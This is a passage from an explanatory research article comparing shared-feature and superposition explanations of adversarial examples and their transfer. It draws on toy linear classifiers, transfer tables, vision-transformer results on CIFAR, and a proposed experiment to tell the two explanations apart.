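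To find out which features disappeared, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested. The ordinary network dropped none at two of those levels.

This result depends heavily on how Elimadi defined the two groups. The network reconstructs its input, so there are no labels for a feature to predict, and "non-robust" only means weak. A feature 30 times weaker than another contributes about 900 times less to the squared error, so dropping it adds little error. The experiment doesn't show that adversarial training removes features that are non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

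If adversarial training removes non-robust features from real networks, the ResNet-18 results fit the shared-feature explanation equally well, because removing those features would reduce superposition whether or not superposition had caused the vulnerability. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) earlier proposed a mechanism closer to interference. They attribute some adversarial examples to small, dense mixtures that build up in a network's hidden weights during ordinary training, and argue that adversarial training removes these mixtures.

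### Predicting attacks from overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested the superposition explanation on an artificial classification task. Each input contains one block of numbers per class, and most of the numbers are zero. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then scores each class. Because the researchers can recalculate the correct class after any perturbation, they can count an attack as successful only if it changes the prediction but not the correct class.

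For an L2 attack that raises the score of class t relative to that of class s, the best perturbation is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₜ and wₛ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The attack changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between that number's own direction and wₜ − wₛ. In the three-feature example, an attack from class 1 towards class 3 changes the features in the proportions −0.29, +0.71 and +0.29. It thus raises the evidence for class 2 more than the evidence for class 3.

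The researchers compared this prediction with perturbations found by PGD. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. A close match is almost inevitable in a linear network, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. The match was about as good when the researchers added a nonlinear step to the output.

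Changing the amount of superposition is a better test of the explanation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks failed at every budget tested. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. The larger number of classes can't be the main reason, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions reached 87.2%.

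### Similar arrangements and transfer

Separately trained networks will share these weaknesses only if something makes their arrangements similar. Stevinson and colleagues propose that correlations in the training data do this. They created three versions of the data. In one, the inputs were independent. In another, each input was paired with one from another class, so that both were active together. In the third, the classes formed a circle, and neighbouring classes were often active together. The researchers trained ten networks on each version and compared all 45 pairs:

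| Training data | Similarity of overlaps (six classes, two dimensions) | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired inputs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Circle of classes | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity score is the correlation between two networks' lists of overlaps, and the transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on one network that also worked on the other.

The first row fits the shared-feature explanation least well. Every network had to use the same evidence to solve the task, and accuracy was above 95%, yet attacks almost never transferred. Networks can apparently rely on the same useful information without sharing adversarial examples if they arrange that information differently.

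The correlations changed the inputs as well as the networks, and the change in inputs could itself explain the rise in transfer. When neighbouring classes are active together, more inputs may be nearly tied between two classes and so easier to misclassify. A stricter test would check whether, among pairs of networks trained on the same version of the data, attacks transfer better between those with more similar arrangements.

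Two networks can have similar arrangements even if their internal directions differ. Stevinson and colleagues prove that rotating all of a network's directions together doesn't change the best attacks, because rotation preserves the overlaps between them. Transfer doesn't require similar overlaps, though. The two networks in the proof from *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* compute the same function, so they share every attack on their inputs regardless of their overlaps.

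### Results on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on photographs, placing a narrow layer just before the output. They used the output weights to predict how an attack meant to move an image from one class to another would affect the scores of all the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

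Some of this pattern follows from the design. With a two-dimensional layer, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so an attack has little freedom to change one score without predictably changing the others. However, a similar pattern appeared without a narrow layer when the researchers used stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. This reduced the number of dimensions the network mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

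Networks with different random starting weights developed similar overlaps between classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between two networks' overlaps was 0.99 with two dimensions and 0.80 with ten. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions. This supports the claim that training data shape the arrangement, but Stevinson and colleagues report no transfer rates for the image classifiers, so the evidence that similar arrangements cause transfer comes only from the artificial task.

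Another result suggests that overlaps between classes are not the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. On CIFAR-10, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under L∞ attacks of up to 2 on the 0–255 scale rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the wider network kept a smaller share of its correct answers under attack (15%, compared with 20%). Stevinson and colleagues argue that low capacity can't explain the vulnerability. But the result also conflicts with the simple prediction that less superposition makes a network more robust, although superposition in earlier layers could still be important.

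They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis go further and seriously consider that it may be the primary cause.

One of Stevinson and colleagues' side experiments suggests a way to test what determines transfer. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 several times with a narrow layer. Accuracy was close to 100%, but the classes were arranged in a different order each time. Attacks should transfer poorly between these networks if overlaps at the output determine transfer, but well if shared features do, because the networks started from the same pretrained features. Bortsova and colleagues' results on pretraining make high transfer seem more likely.

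Language models also show evidence of shared interference. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found pairs of apparently unrelated features that interfered with each other in two small models, and used these pairs to shift the predictions of larger models from other families.

### Shared patterns or shared arrangements

Both explanations trace transfer to the training data, but they differ on what the networks share. In the shared-feature explanation, the networks share a predictive pattern from the data, and the perturbation adds that pattern to the image. In the superposition explanation, they share an arrangement of internal features, so the perturbation may move features unrelated to the wrong class and still raise both networks' scores for that class. If a new network also learns nothing from such a perturbation, the perturbation is a transferable bug.

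The explanations also differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues treat robustness as depending on the data and the allowed perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class.

The formal definition of a useful feature can hide this disagreement because it allows any function of the input, including a class score distorted by interference. Such a score is useful on ordinary inputs, and an attack can reverse it, so one could describe two networks with the same arrangement as sharing a non-robust feature. The explanations lead to different predictions only if a shared feature must also meet Engstrom and colleagues' requirement that a new network can learn it from the perturbations and use it on ordinary images.

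Correlated features make the two explanations harder to separate. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words in passages of text. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the networks gave them overlapping directions, and the presence of "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". An attack that adds "December" to strengthen the network's output for "Christmas" would exploit this overlap, but it would also add real evidence, since passages that mention December are more likely to mention Christmas.

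### Learning from relabelled examples

Superposition must also explain why networks trained on relabelled adversarial data can classify ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful internal circuits. But interference alone would not produce this result. In the three-feature example, raising only the evidence for class 2 makes the source network predict class 3. A new network trained on such inputs with the label "class 3" would learn to treat evidence for class 2 as evidence for class 3 and misclassify ordinary inputs.

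Ordinary attacks avoid this problem because they also raise real evidence for the target class. The best attack towards class 3 changes the features in these proportions:

| Starting class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −0.29 | +0.71 | +0.29 |
| Class 2 | +0.71 | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Average | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.29 |

The misleading changes depend on the starting class and partly cancel out, but feature 3 increases every time, so a new network can learn that feature 3 indicates class 3. Superposition is compatible with the relabelling result, but the new network learns from a feature in the perturbation that really predicts the class.

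The example also implies that networks should learn less from fixed targets, because every image labelled as class 3 then comes from the same starting class and the misleading changes don't cancel out. Ilyas and colleagues found this, but networks could also learn the wrong rule from the visible objects, so their result can't separate the two causes.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

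Nakkiran's non-transferring examples fit both explanations, because they neither fooled new networks nor taught them anything useful. The explanations disagree about whether examples can transfer without teaching. Researchers could look for such examples in the artificial task:

1. Train several networks separately on data that give them similar arrangements.
2. For each target class, use the unperturbed data to find changes to the input that make that class no more likely to be correct.
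3. Attack one network using only those changes.
4. Measure how often the other networks then predict the target class.
5. Label the perturbed inputs with the target class, train a new network on them and test it on unperturbed inputs.

The superposition explanation predicts that these attacks will transfer and that the new network will do no better than chance. If transfer requires shared predictive patterns, the attacks should fail on the other networks. The second step matters because features that overlap inside the network may also predict one another in the data, as with "December" and "Christmas".

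Success in the artificial task would not show how often this happens with photographs. To test image classifiers, researchers could train networks on the same images with output directions fixed in advance, giving some networks the same arrangement of classes and others a shuffled one. If attacks transferred much less often between networks with different arrangements, despite equal accuracy and equal vulnerability to direct attacks, the arrangement would probably be contributing to transfer. The researchers would also need to check, for example with rebuilt images, that shuffling the classes had not changed which patterns the earlier layers learned.
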